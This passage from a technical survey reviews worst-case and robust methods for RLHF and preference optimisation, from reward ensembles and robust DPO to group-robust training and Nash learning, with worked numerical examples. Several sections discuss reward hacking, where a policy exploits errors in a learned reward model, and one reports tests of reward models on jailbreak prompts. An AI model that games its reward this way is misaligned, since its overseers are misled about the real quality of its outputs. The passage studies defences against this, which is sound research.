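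Liu and colleagues tested their method, Max-Min, on traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose monitoring, a tomato-watering game and RLHF. In the RLHF test, a 70-million-parameter model supplied the estimated reward and an 8-billion-parameter model supplied the "true" one. Max-Min had better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and co-authors' method, which penalises the chi-squared divergence without the correction for $\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]^2$, and its true rewards were competitive with those of the other methods.

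Max-Min optimises the worst-case return, so this result mainly confirms that the algorithm works. A second, more informative test on the traffic and pandemic tasks used 1,000 rewards drawn at each of several correlations, including some not used in training. Max-Min had higher and steadier average returns over a wide range of correlations.

### Reward ensembles

Another way to build an uncertainty set is to train several reward models and treat their disagreement as a measure of the error. Coste and co-authors brought worst-case optimisation over such ensembles to language models in 2023. Eisenstein and co-authors concluded in the title of another 2023 paper that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

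Yan and colleagues' method from 2024, Reward-Robust RLHF, avoids relying on the worst case alone. With $J_i$ for the RLHF objective under reward model $i$ and $\hat J$ for the objective under a nominal reward model, it maximises

$$\lambda\,\hat J(\pi)+(1-\lambda)\min_i J_i(\pi).$$

The ensemble has five output heads on one shared Llama 3 8B model. Each head outputs a mean and a standard deviation. For each response, the nominal reward comes from the head with the smallest standard deviation. At $\lambda=1$ the method is ordinary RLHF.

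They trained Llama 3 8B with several values of $\lambda$ and measured average accuracy on general benchmarks such as science questions and arithmetic. After 200 steps, accuracy was 0.99 per cent higher than under ordinary RLHF at $\lambda=0.4$ and 1.40 per cent higher at $\lambda=0.6$. After 800 steps, the gains were 2.42 per cent at $\lambda=0.4$ and 2.03 per cent at $\lambda=0.6$. Ordinary RLHF got worse on some tests between 200 and 800 steps, as expected if the policy increasingly exploits errors. But benchmark accuracy is only an indirect sign of reward hacking, and the gains are modest.

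Yan and colleagues suggest that taking the minimum of the five heads works partly because it narrows the range of rewards, which brings training closer to using a constant reward that changes nothing. In a test with purely random rewards, performance did fall less under the minimum than under a single random reward. But narrowing cannot be the whole explanation, because averaging the heads should then have worked better than taking the minimum, and in their comparison it worked worse. For five independent normal scores with a standard deviation of 1, the mean has a standard deviation of 0.45, compared with 0.67 for the minimum. A more plausible reason is that the minimum penalises responses on which the heads disagree.

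The objective averages each head's scores over responses and then takes the minimum, while the experiments appear to take the minimum for each response separately, which is more cautious. If one head scores two responses 1 and 0 and another scores them 0 and 1, a policy that uses each response half the time averages 0.5 under either head. Taking the minimum for each response gives the policy 0. Rectangular sets of transition probabilities overstate the risk in the same way.

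In a more recent RLHF test by Liu and colleagues, an ensemble improved the true reward only slightly over the reference policy and had a lower worst-case return than Max-Min. The two approaches can be combined by using an ensemble to estimate the reward for Max-Min.

### Penalties for rarely compared responses

Disagreement between models is an indirect sign of uncertainty. Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, derive it from the comparisons themselves. They give each response an interval of radius $\kappa(x,y)$ around its estimated reward. The worst case is the bottom of every interval, so the robust policy is

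$$\pi_{\mathrm{rob}}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r(x,y)-\kappa(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-\kappa(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Developers can therefore reweight an existing DPO policy without retraining it. A radius that is the same for every response has no effect, because the extra factor cancels.

To set the radii, they treat the responses to a prompt as points in a graph and join each pair with a weight equal to the number of times labellers compared it. A response with few or indirect connections to the others gets a large radius. Formally,

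$$\kappa(x,y)=\sqrt{\rho}\,\sqrt{(L^\dagger)_{yy}},$$

where $L^\dagger$ is the pseudo-inverse of the graph's Laplacian matrix and $\rho$ sets the confidence level. If labellers compared A with B 100 times and B with C 4 times, the second factor is 0.18 for A, 0.17 for B and 0.34 for C. With $\sqrt\rho=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the penalty cuts the odds of C against A to about a fifth of their former value.

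Ahmed and colleagues prove that the intervals contain the true rewards with high probability if the Bradley-Terry model holds, the rewards are bounded, and comparisons connect all the responses. The required radius can be very large. For three responses, rewards between −1 and 1 and 95 per cent confidence, their formula makes $\sqrt\rho$ about 23 times the square root of an unspecified constant. If that constant is 1, C's penalty exceeds A's by 3.6, although their true rewards can differ by at most 2. The theorem does not apply to many preference datasets, because they have just one pair per prompt, which leaves every other response unconnected.

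In a gridworld with risky and safe actions, the method achieved a return of 0.609, against 0.570 for DPO, with 73 per cent fewer constraint violations. The language-model test is much weaker evidence. It used Qwen2.5-0.5B on HH-RLHF and replaced the graph-based radius with a score based on the model's own margin between the two responses. Accuracy stayed at 0.58, with a confidence interval from 0.48 to about 0.67. The gap in log-probability between preferred and rejected responses rose from 21.97 to 23.05, whereas in the gridworld the margins were smaller, a sign of caution.

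### Choosing among several responses

Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy on it. In best-of-$N$ sampling, they generate $N$ responses and keep the one with the highest score. Jinnai and co-authors added penalties to this rule in 2024. A policy that always gives response $y$ has a KL divergence of $-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ from the reference, so the KL version picks the response with the highest

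$$\hat r(x,y)+\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

A Wasserstein version instead subtracts $\beta$ times the average distance between the response's text embedding and those of the other samples, which steers the choice away from outliers.

Ichihara and colleagues use the reward adversary of Brekelmans and colleagues to explain why such penalties help. Their own variant draws a response at random from the KL-regularised distribution over the samples. The robustness theorem applies to this variant but not directly to the deterministic rule. The lower bound on the expected reward still holds for the deterministic rule, because it holds for every policy. The deterministic rule lacks only the guarantee that no randomised choice has a better worst case.

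In tests on AlpacaFarm and HH-RLHF, a simpler rule that penalises length did as well as the earlier penalties or better. The KL penalty also grows with length, because the log-probability of a text falls with every token. If each token has a probability of 0.5, the penalty before multiplying by $\beta$ is 69 for 100 tokens and 139 for 200. Part of the benefit of the KL penalty may therefore come from discouraging long answers that the reward model overrates.

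### True rewards outside the set

An ensemble does not protect against errors that all its members share. Suppose five reward models all overrate a response by 2, plus independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. Taking the minimum of their scores lowers the result by about 0.6 on average, so the response is still overrated by about 1.4. If labellers tended to prefer false answers in a confident tone, all five models would probably learn to reward that tone. The heads in Reward-Robust RLHF share a base model and a dataset, which makes shared errors more likely. Yan and colleagues suggest adding reward models trained on other data.

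The true reward may also depend on something that no model in the set measures. In 2020, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found conditions under which every reward that omits one of the attributes people care about leads to catastrophe. Cross and colleagues show that including all the attributes isn't enough to prevent this. In their model, people's values and the agent's reward both increase with every attribute but may trade the attributes off differently. Unlimited optimisation of some such reward will drive human value down to a level $\eta$ or below exactly when the best achievable trade-offs include one that people value at $\eta$ or less. In their example, an agent that runs a restaurant, and whose reward increases with both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, can still sacrifice satisfaction completely for more meals.

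Cross and colleagues also consider rewards that differ from human values by more than $\alpha$ in less than a fraction $\beta$ of situations (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty). However small $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are, some reward that meets this condition is highest in the situation people like least. Adding a very thin spike to the human values at that situation produces such a reward. They acknowledge that this proves catastrophic rewards exist, but not that training is likely to produce them.

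The theorem also assumes unlimited optimisation, and worst-case methods work by limiting it. Suppose values lie between 0 and 1, and a policy makes no situation more than $M$ times as likely as it was when developers checked the reward. The policy's true average value can then fall below its average score by at most $\alpha+M\beta$. With $\alpha=0.05$, $\beta=0.001$ and $M=100$, the gap is at most 0.15, wherever the spike is. Cross and colleagues recommend quantilisers, which choose at random from the top-scoring share of options. A quantiliser that uses the top 1 per cent has $M=100$, and best-of-$N$ sampling has $M=N$.

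Liu and colleagues offer a related defence. Their uncertainty set includes rewards that depend on features nobody has thought of, provided that the correlation is right, so it doesn't require a list of the ways a reward model can fail. They also built a version called Linear Max-Min, which assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It did best when that assumption held but lost much of its advantage when the test rewards included features missing from training, while Max-Min's performance barely changed. A broad set can therefore cover some overlooked features that a more specific one leaves out.

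Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose the correlation, and they picked the value that gave the best worst-case return. Developers could estimate it by asking people to rate a sample of the reference policy's responses, if those ratings measure the true reward. Even knowing the exact correlation would not constrain rewards for behaviour the reference policy never shows. The adversary can make the reward for such behaviour arbitrarily low, and Liu and colleagues left runs that reached it out of their worst-case returns. The guarantee therefore favours small departures from the reference policy, which makes it least useful when the reference policy rarely gives good answers.

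## Protecting the worst-served group or objective

The reward sets in the previous section contained different estimates of one true reward. A developer may instead have several rewards that are all correct, such as one for each group of users, or separate scores for helpfulness and safety. The uncertainty set is then built from these rewards, and the adversary chooses how much weight each one gets. The purpose is to avoid neglecting any group or objective, rather than to guard against estimation error, but much of the mathematics still applies.

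### Several rewards in one decision process

A multi-objective MDP has one set of states and actions but several rewards $r^1,\dots,r^N$, so each policy $\pi$ has a return $R_i(\pi)$ for each reward. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy has at least as high a return for every reward and a higher return for at least one. There are usually many such policies, so the developer needs a rule for choosing one.

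The most common rule fixes a weight for each objective and maximises the weighted sum of returns. If the objectives share the same transitions, this is an ordinary MDP whose reward is the weighted sum of the $r^i$. The worst-case rule maximises the lowest return instead, and it leaves the weights to the adversary:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_i R_i(\pi)\;=\;\max_\pi\ \min_{w\in\Delta}\ \sum_i w_i R_i(\pi),$$

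where $\Delta$ is the set of non-negative weights that add up to one. The two sides are equal because a weighted average is never below its smallest term, and the adversary can put all the weight on that term. Each choice of $w$ corresponds to one reward, $\sum_i w_i r^i$. The right-hand side is therefore a robust MDP with uncertain rewards, and the linear program from the previous section solves it.

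This depends on the objectives sharing a transition kernel. Grand-Clément notes that if each objective has its own, the problem is NP-hard in general, even with two objectives. The problem remains tractable for a language model that answers a single prompt, because its transitions are known.

Some policies that are optimal under the worst-case rule could be improved on one objective without doing worse on another. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, no policy can get a return above 1 on the first objective, so the rule ranks a policy with returns of 1 and 1 equally with one with returns of 1 and 2. Choosing the tied policy with the highest total return always gives a Pareto-optimal result. The worst-case rule also excludes some reasonable compromises. Another policy in the example has returns of 0.5 and 4, but tie-breaking can't select it because its lower return is below 1.

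### MaxMin-RLHF

In 2024, Chakraborty and co-authors applied this rule to groups of annotators in a method called MaxMin-RLHF. They first showed that a single reward model cannot represent groups whose preferences differ.

Two groups and one pair of responses are enough to show why. Suppose 90 per cent of annotators belong to a group that prefers A with probability 0.8, and the other 10 per cent to a group that prefers A with probability 0.2. A reward model trained on everyone's labels fits $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=0.74$. This is off by 0.06 for the majority and by 0.54 for the minority. With two groups, the error for a group with share $\eta$ is

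$$(1-\eta)\,|p_1-p_2|,$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two groups' probabilities of preferring A. No other single number avoids the problem, because the two errors always add up to at least 0.6. The theorem of Chakraborty and co-authors extends this to the trained policy. It gives a lower bound on how far the policy falls short for a group, and the bound rises as the group's preferences differ more from those of the others and as its share shrinks.

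Their method first finds the groups. It starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best explains that person's labels. It then retrains each reward model on the labels of its own annotators, and repeats both steps. With a reward $r_u$ for each group $u$, the policy solves

$$\max_\pi\ \min_u\ \mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

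In each round, the algorithm estimates every group's average reward under the current policy, then updates the policy using the reward model of the group with the lowest average.

How much the majority loses from this depends on whether there is a good compromise. Suppose there is no KL penalty, the majority values response A at 1 and B at 0, and the minority values A at 0 and B at 1. The worst-case policy gives each response half the time, so both groups get 0.5 on average. If the majority makes up 90 per cent of the population, the population average falls from 0.9, the result of always giving A, to 0.5. If both groups value a third response, C, at 0.8, the worst-case policy always gives C, and the average falls only to 0.8.

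In tests on GPT-2 and Tulu 2 7B, Chakraborty and co-authors reported win rates more than 16 per cent better than ordinary RLHF on average, and over 33 per cent better for minority groups, with no loss to the majority. The absence of a loss is plausible in the GPT-2 test because one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones, and a review can easily be both. It may not hold for other groups.

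The clustering step needs several labels from each person. Suppose the two reward models are already correct and give preferences of 0.8 and 0.2, as above. The step then puts an annotator in the wrong group 20 per cent of the time if they have labelled one such pair, and 6 per cent of the time if they have labelled five. With one label per person, the method can also find groups that do not exist. If everyone prefers A with probability 0.68, it can put the people who happened to choose A in one cluster and those who happened to choose B in another, and the fitted rewards then show total disagreement between the two clusters.

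### Group Robust Preference Optimization

Ramesh and co-authors removed the reward models in 2024. They called their method Group Robust Preference Optimization, whose initials usually stand for Group Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated reinforcement-learning algorithm. It takes the groups as given and solves

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\omega\in\Delta}\ \sum_g \omega_g L_g(\theta),$$

where $L_g$ is the average DPO loss on the comparisons from group $g$.

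Training alternates between two updates. The first multiplies each group's weight by $e^{\eta L_g}$, with step size $\eta$, and rescales the weights to sum to one. The second takes a gradient step on the policy using the weighted loss. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.4 and 0.9. With $\eta=1$, the second group's weight rises to 0.62 after one round and, if the losses stay the same, to 0.99 after ten. The weights therefore depend on each group's accumulated loss, whereas KL-DPO weights each comparison by its current loss alone. Once the second group's loss falls below the first group's, the first group's weight starts to recover.

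The set contains every mix of the listed groups, so the trained policy's average loss is no higher than its loss on the worst group, apart from sampling error, even if the proportions of the groups change. This does not protect groups that aren't on the list.

Ramesh and co-authors fine-tuned Gemma-2B on survey answers from five countries. They reported better results for the worst-performing groups and smaller gaps between groups. The prompt identified the group, so the policy could learn a different answer for each country. That makes the task easier than in MaxMin-RLHF, where the prompt doesn't identify the group and one policy has to serve everyone.

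A group can have a high loss even when the policy serves it well. Suppose 95 per cent of one group prefers the same answer, while another group splits 60 to 40. A policy that fits both groups perfectly has losses of 0.20 and 0.67, so the adversary keeps adding weight to the second group even when its loss can fall no further. The first group's loss only has to stay below 0.67, which the policy can achieve by predicting that just 51 per cent of the group prefers the answer that 95 per cent actually prefer. In practice the first group keeps some weight for a while and the policy learns more of its preference than this, but the objective does not require it. Subtracting each group's lowest attainable loss from its actual loss would solve the problem, though the developer would have to estimate that lowest loss first.

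### Choosing the weights while generating text

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, leave the language model unchanged and solve the game each time it writes a few more words. Their method, RMOD, works with objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness rather than groups of people. For each objective $g$, they train a value function $V_g(z)$, which predicts the final reward if the model writes the block of text $z$ next and then continues as usual. The policy for the next block solves

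$$\max_\pi\ \min_{w\in\Delta}\ \lambda\sum_g w_g\,\mathbb E_{z\sim\pi}[V_g(z)]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $\lambda$ does the job of $1/\beta$ in RLHF. The objective is linear in the weights and concave in the policy, so the maximum and the minimum can change places. For fixed weights, the best policy has the familiar exponential form, and substituting it leaves a convex problem in the weights alone:

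$$w^*=\arg\min_{w\in\Delta}\ \log\,\mathbb E_{z\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\exp\Big(\lambda\sum_g w_g V_g(z)\Big)\Big].$$

At the solution, all objectives with positive weight have the same expected value, and those with zero weight have values at least as high.

In the main experiments the model writes 16 candidate blocks of 16 tokens each. The algorithm scores each candidate on every objective, adjusts the weights for a fixed number of steps, keeps the candidate with the highest weighted score, and repeats the process for the next block.

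Keeping only the top candidate departs from the theory. Suppose candidates A and B are equally likely, and A has a value of 1 on the first objective and 0 on the second, while B has values of 0.2 and 0.8. At $\lambda=1$, the solution of the game gives the first objective a weight of 0.18 and chooses A three eighths of the time, so the expected value is 0.5 on both objectives. With the same weights, keeping only the top candidate always selects B, and the first objective gets only 0.2.

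The effect of $\lambda$ also differs from the theory. Son and colleagues state that a low $\lambda$ spreads the weights evenly and a high one concentrates them on the worst objective, and their experiments show this pattern. But in the two-candidate example, the exact solution puts all the weight on the second objective when $\lambda$ is below about 0.64, and approaches equal weights as $\lambda$ grows. The experiments probably differ because the algorithm starts from equal weights and takes smaller steps when $\lambda$ is small, so it stops long before it reaches the exact solution.

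The tests used gemma-2-2b-it, a model with about 2 billion parameters. On HH-RLHF prompts, Son and colleagues had GPT-4o score helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and counted a win when the lower of a response's two scores beat the lower score of the original model's response:

| Method | Worst-case win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| RMOD | 59.1 |
| Model fine-tuned on RMOD's responses | 57.9 |
| Same decoding with equal weights | 57.6 |
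| Reinforcement learning on the equally weighted reward | 54.6 |
| DPO on the equally weighted reward | 52.8 |

If GPT-4o judged about as many prompts as the 1,024 in the reward-model tests, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Most of the improvement from the adversarial weights is therefore hard to distinguish from chance in this test. Gains measured by the reward models were larger, at up to 20 per cent, but the value functions had learned from those same reward models.

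With five objectives, equal weights led to lower safety in exchange for higher scores on the other objectives. RMOD raised safety and, according to Son and colleagues, lowered the other scores only slightly. RMOD still did better than equal weights with up to ten objectives, but the lowest reward fell under both methods as objectives were added, because it is harder to find a response that does well on all of them.

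RMOD takes 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens, compared with 3.14 for the same decoding with ordinary weights and 0.32 for the model on its own. Nearly all the extra time therefore goes into generating and scoring candidates. The fine-tuned copy in the table avoids this delay because it generates a single response at normal speed.

### Training for every stated trade-off

RMOD produces one compromise for all users. MAESTRO, the method in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026), instead lets each user state the weights in the prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". It trains one model to follow any such instruction, and the adversary selects the training instructions.

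Write $J_w(\pi)$ for the weighted reward of the model's responses when the prompt asks for weights $w$. MAESTRO solves

$$\max_\theta\ \min_{\alpha}\ \mathbb E_{w\sim\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[J_w(\pi_\theta)\big].$$

The Dirichlet distribution $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)$ generates random weights that add up to one. With two objectives, $\alpha=(1,1)$ makes every trade-off equally likely, larger values favour even trade-offs, and smaller values favour extreme ones.

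As with prompt shift, the adversary matters only because no real model follows every instruction perfectly. Training such a model on an average can make it worse on uncommon trade-offs in exchange for gains on common ones. Suppose a change to the policy raises the return by 0.1 for 95 per cent of the sampled trade-offs and lowers it by 1 for the other 5 per cent. The average rises by 0.045, so ordinary training favours the change. In general, it favours a change that lowers the return by $b$ for a share $p$ of the trade-offs and raises it by $a$ for the rest whenever $pb<(1-p)a$.

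The developer's choice of $\alpha$ determines how often each trade-off is sampled. Under $\mathrm{Dir}(5,5)$, about 0.2 per cent of samples give one objective at least 90 per cent of the weight, compared with 20 per cent under a uniform distribution. Lee and colleagues found $\mathrm{Dir}(5,5)$ to be the best of three fixed choices when balancing harmlessness against helpfulness, but the worst when balancing humour against helpfulness.

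In each round, the algorithm samples eight sets of weights, scores the model's responses, and adjusts $\alpha$ towards trade-offs with low returns. It then updates the policy with PPO on trade-offs sampled from the new distribution. When adjusting $\alpha$, it replaces each reward with its approximate rank within the batch, so that an objective with a wide range of scores does not dominate. The adversary's objective therefore differs slightly from the formula above.

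A trade-off can also have a low return even when the model already serves it as well as possible. Suppose three responses score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6) on two objectives. A user who cares about only one objective can get 1, while a user who weights them equally can get at most 0.6. Even with a perfect model, equal weights would have the lowest return, so the adversary would choose them.

Lee and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on BeaverTails, a dataset about safety, and on summaries of Reddit posts. The table gives the lowest return over the trade-offs tested, followed by the average:

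| Method | Harmless and helpful | Humorous and helpful | Brief and faithful summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 0.29 / 0.98 | 0.35 / 1.00 | −0.27 / 0.33 |
| Bone Soups | 0.41 / 1.12 | 0.67 / 1.23 | −0.18 / 0.65 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.02 / 0.83 | −0.05 / 0.90 | −0.24 / 0.33 |
| Panacea | 0.32 / 0.77 | 0.20 / 0.77 | −0.62 / 0.67 |
| MAESTRO | 0.76 / 1.32 | 1.08 / 1.51 | −0.28 / 0.60 |

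The first two methods merge separately trained models, and the next two train a single model on a distribution of trade-offs that does not adapt to the policy. On BeaverTails, MAESTRO had the highest worst-case return and the highest average, so robustness did not visibly lower average performance. On summaries, it ranked fourth of five on worst-case return and third on the average. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the two summary scores being nearly independent, which leaves little trade-off to learn.

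These comparisons do not isolate the adversary's effect, because the other methods differ from MAESTRO in many ways. A fairer test replaced only the adversary, using fixed distributions instead. In that test on HH-RLHF, the adversary had a modest advantage for the pair harmlessness and helpfulness, and a much larger one for humour and helpfulness. This is decent evidence that adaptive sampling helps when the developer does not know in advance which trade-offs are hard.

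### Nested shifts of group, prompt and preference

A list of groups assumes that each group's own prompts and preferences stay the same. TPO, the method of Jian and Yang, allows them to change as well. Its objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\omega:\ \frac12\|\omega-\alpha\|_1\le\rho}\ \sum_g\omega_g\ \max_{Q_g\in\mathcal U_g}\mathbb E_{Q_g}[\ell],$$

where $\alpha$ now lists the groups' shares of the training data and $\mathcal U_g$ contains the possible distributions of comparisons within group $g$.

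For each comparison, the adversary first makes the preference less favourable to the policy, which adds the margin penalty described in the section on wrong labels. It then shifts each group's prompts by perturbing their embeddings, and finally moves weight between groups. If the groups make up 70, 20 and 10 per cent of the data and their worst-case losses are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, the average loss is 0.49. A radius of $\rho=0.2$ lets the adversary move 20 per cent of the total weight from the first group to the third, which raises the loss to 0.59. With no limit on $\rho$, only the third group would count, so limiting the radius is a way to protect small groups without ignoring the others.

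When the two inner radii are zero, this is the objective of Group Robust Preference Optimization with a limit on the group weights. When the radii are positive, all three shifts can be at their worst simultaneously. Rectangular sets in robust MDPs have the same drawback.

Jian and Yang report that TPO performs as well as or better than DPO and several robust alternatives under a range of shifts. They also prove that, for log-linear policies, the estimated parameters converge at a rate of about $n_{\min}^{-1/4}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of comparisons from the smallest group. This is the same slow rate as for Wasserstein DPO, and extra data from the larger groups does not improve it.

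### Choosing the groups

The smallest groups also make it hard to tell which group is worst off. Suppose 20 groups all have a true loss of 0.5, with 100 comparisons each and a standard deviation of 0.5 across individual comparisons. Each group's average loss then has a standard error of 0.05, and the highest of the 20 averages will, on average, be about 0.09 too high. The adversary will give extra weight to a group whose measured loss is highest only by chance.

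Developers often have no group labels, or only demographic ones. Son and colleagues cite two 2023 studies showing that demographic information does not necessarily predict what an individual wants. Worst-case methods that reweight individual comparisons don't need group labels, but Zhu and colleagues warn that these methods can produce overly conservative policies with low confidence.

Even with perfect data, the result depends on how the developer divides people into groups. Suppose a population consists of four equal groups: young and old people in cities, and young and old people in the countryside. Young city dwellers and old country dwellers all want answer A, and the other two groups all want answer B. If the developer divides people only by age or only by region, a policy that always gives A satisfies half of each group. No other policy has a better worst case, so always giving A looks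 fair. Dividing people by both age and region shows that this policy never gives two of the four groups what they want. The policy with the best worst case now gives A and B equally often.

Splitting groups into subgroups can never raise the guarantee, because a group's average is at least as high as that of its worst-off subgroup. It reveals neglect that is hidden in the averages of broad groups, but leaves less data for each group. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 groups, so a dataset of 10,000 comparisons would contain about ten per group.

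## Preferences that no single reward can represent

A preference dataset rarely records why a labeller chose one response over another. Two people may have judged by different criteria, or the same person may have followed different instructions on different days. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training on their feedback removes it from the answers. This saves most users a few lines of reading, but low-income students lose advice they badly need.

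### What a fitted reward adds up

A reward model has to merge all these judgements into one score per response. Suppose labellers compare every pair of responses to a prompt equally often, and there is no limit on the data. At the best Bradley-Terry fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to each reward is zero, which gives

$$\sum_{y'\ne y}\Pr(y\succ y')=\sum_{y'\ne y}\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)\quad\text{for every response } y.$$

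The right-hand side is larger for a response with a higher reward. The fitted rewards therefore rank the responses by their average win rate against the others, a voting rule known as the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for fits that include a small regularisation term, which ensures that a best fit exists.

The response with the highest average win rate need not have the highest average value to people. In the following example, 60 per cent of labellers rank the responses A, B, C and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A:

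| Response | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average value | Average win rate | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| C | 0 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.20 | −1.24 |

A has the highest average value, and 60 per cent of labellers prefer it to each of the others. B still gets the highest fitted reward, because everyone prefers B to C. The fitted rewards imply that 58 per cent of labellers prefer B to A, although only 40 per cent do. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reference policy that produces the three responses equally often, the trained policy produces B about 95 per cent of the time. If the labellers had never seen C, A would have received a higher reward than B.

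The 60 per cent majority could make A rank first by falsely claiming to prefer C to B. The average win rates would then be 0.6 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.4 for B. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count in general gives annotators an incentive to misreport their preferences.

More comparisons do not help, because they do not show how strongly people feel. If B were worth 1.5 to the 40 per cent instead of 1, its average value would be 0.72 and it would be the best response on average, but every label would stay the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always rank responses correctly by their average value.

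An uncertainty set of rewards has the same difficulty. If its radius shrinks as data accumulate, the set converges to a reward that ranks B first and eventually excludes every reward that ranks A first. A large fixed radius would keep such rewards in the set, but the comparisons do not show how large it has to be.

The Borda count ranks responses in the same order as their average value if people's departures from that average are independent across responses and have the same well-behaved distribution for each response. The count ignores how strongly people feel, which can also be an advantage because it prevents a few people with extreme preferences from dominating the result.

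### Two criteria in one dataset

HH-RLHF, which many of the tests in earlier sections used, contains hidden context by construction. Labellers judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, and a reward model trained on both halves isn't told which criterion applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one:

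| Reward model | Harmful answer scored higher (%) | Accuracy on helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Harmlessness labels only | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Both, ordinary training | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Both, distribution of scores, average | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| Both, distribution of scores, lowest 1% | 13.4 | 66.2 |

The last two rows come from their own method, distributional preference learning, which predicts a distribution of scores for each response. The spread of the distribution is meant to reflect disagreement between hidden criteria, so it should remain even with unlimited data. Ranking responses by the bottom of the distribution is a cautious rule, similar to using the worst case over the criteria. It halved the failures of the ordinary model but lowered accuracy by 2 points, which is a good result for a method that never learns which criterion produced a label.

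These results also suggest another explanation for the gain that Wu and colleagues found with Dr. DPO on unaltered HH-RLHF data. They took the gain as a sign that some of the labels were wrong, but some of the comparisons that their method discounts may be correct by the other criterion.

### Preferences that form a cycle

In the example above, average value was at least a reward that a large enough set could contain. When preferences form a cycle, no reward fits them at all. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three responses as follows:

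- The first group ranks them A, B, C.
- The second group ranks them B, C, A.
- The third group ranks them C, A, B.

In one example, two thirds of the population prefer response A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A reward that reproduced these majorities would need $r(A)>r(B)>r(C)>r(A)$, which is impossible. Zeng and colleagues note that modelling preferences with a reward function assumes they are transitive. Each person's preferences in this example are transitive, but the majority preferences form a cycle.

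The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair. Adding more rewards to an uncertainty set cannot make it include the true preferences, because no single reward can produce a cycle of majority preferences. MaxMin-RLHF could represent the cycle with one reward per group, but only if it identified the groups correctly.

A tiny change in the population can also change the outcome. If the groups make up 34, 33 and 33 per cent, A has the highest average win rate, at 0.505. Without a KL penalty, RLHF would always give A, even though 66 per cent of people prefer C to A.

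### A policy that no other policy beats

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a model that takes two responses and predicts the probability $P(y\succ y'\mid x)$ that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. The table of these probabilities is the preference kernel. The chance that policy $\pi$ beats policy $\pi'$ is the average of $P(y\succ y'\mid x)$ when $\pi$ writes $y$ and $\pi'$ writes $y'$. Nash learning looks for

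$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\pi'}\ P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

This is already a worst-case problem, in which the adversary chooses the competing policy. Any policy wins half the time against a copy of itself, so the value cannot exceed one half. The minimax theorem shows that some policy achieves this bound. This policy is a Nash equilibrium strategy, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also calls it a von Neumann winner.

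When the three groups in the cycle are equal, the Nash policy gives A, B and C equally often. Against a policy that always gives A, it wins half the time on average: half the time when it also gives A, a third when it gives B, and two thirds when it gives C. A policy that always gives A would win only a third of the time against one that always gives C. With groups of 34, 33 and 33 per cent, the Nash policy gives A and C 34 per cent of the time each and B 32 per cent, so a small change in the population now has a small effect. Munos and colleagues make the same comparison with a similar population.

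In the earlier example, Nash learning also removes the influence of the third response, C. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so the Nash policy always gives A, whether or not the labellers saw C. Nash learning still ignores how strongly people prefer one response to another, so it would give A even if B were worth 1.5 to the minority.

In practice, Munos and colleagues keep both players near a reference policy with a KL penalty of weight $\tau$. The game then has a single equilibrium, which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies as a quantal response equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, players choose better responses more often but still sometimes choose worse ones.

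Simple self-play can circle around the equilibrium without settling. The algorithm of Munos and colleagues, Nash-MD, therefore pits the policy against an opponent $\pi_t^{\mathrm{mix}}$, a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. With step size $\eta$, the update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\ \propto\ \pi_t^{\mathrm{mix}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,P(y\succ\pi_t^{\mathrm{mix}})\big),\qquad \pi_t^{\mathrm{mix}}\propto\pi_t^{\,1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,\eta\tau}.$$

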